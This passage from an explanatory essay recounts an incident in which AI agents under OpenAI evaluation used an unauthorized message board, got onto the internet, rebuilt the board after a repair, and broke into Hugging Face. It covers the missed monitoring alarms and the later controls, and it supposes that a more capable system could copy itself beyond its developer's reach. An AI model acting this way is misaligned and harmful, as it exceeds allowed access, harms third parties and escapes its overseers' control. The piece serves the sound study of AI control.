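OpenAI's own mistakes were at least as important. One of its teams had noticed agents using an unauthorized message board and getting onto the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but that the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July, OpenAI repaired the system that the agents had been misusing and restarted the tests. The company already had monitors that read agents' reasoning in many other settings,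 but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes between what a controller can do and what it will do, and the unused monitors are an example of that difference. The incident is poor evidence that such agents are impossible to control, because nobody had made a full attempt to control them.

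On July 19, OpenAI investigated after another alert and began stopping the tests. The next day it linked the agents to the attack, and it later locked away the research model's weights. The incident never became loss of control in the strict sense. Humans could recover because the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers and were mainly trying to pass a test rather than to keep running.

People can also learn from a failure they recover from. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models during tests like these, and for the most severe alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After a permanent loss of control, nobody could introduce such a rule. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents had rebuilt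 their message board by July 8, eleven days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them. A more capable system that wanted to avoid being shut down could use eleven days to copy itself to computers that its developer can't reach.
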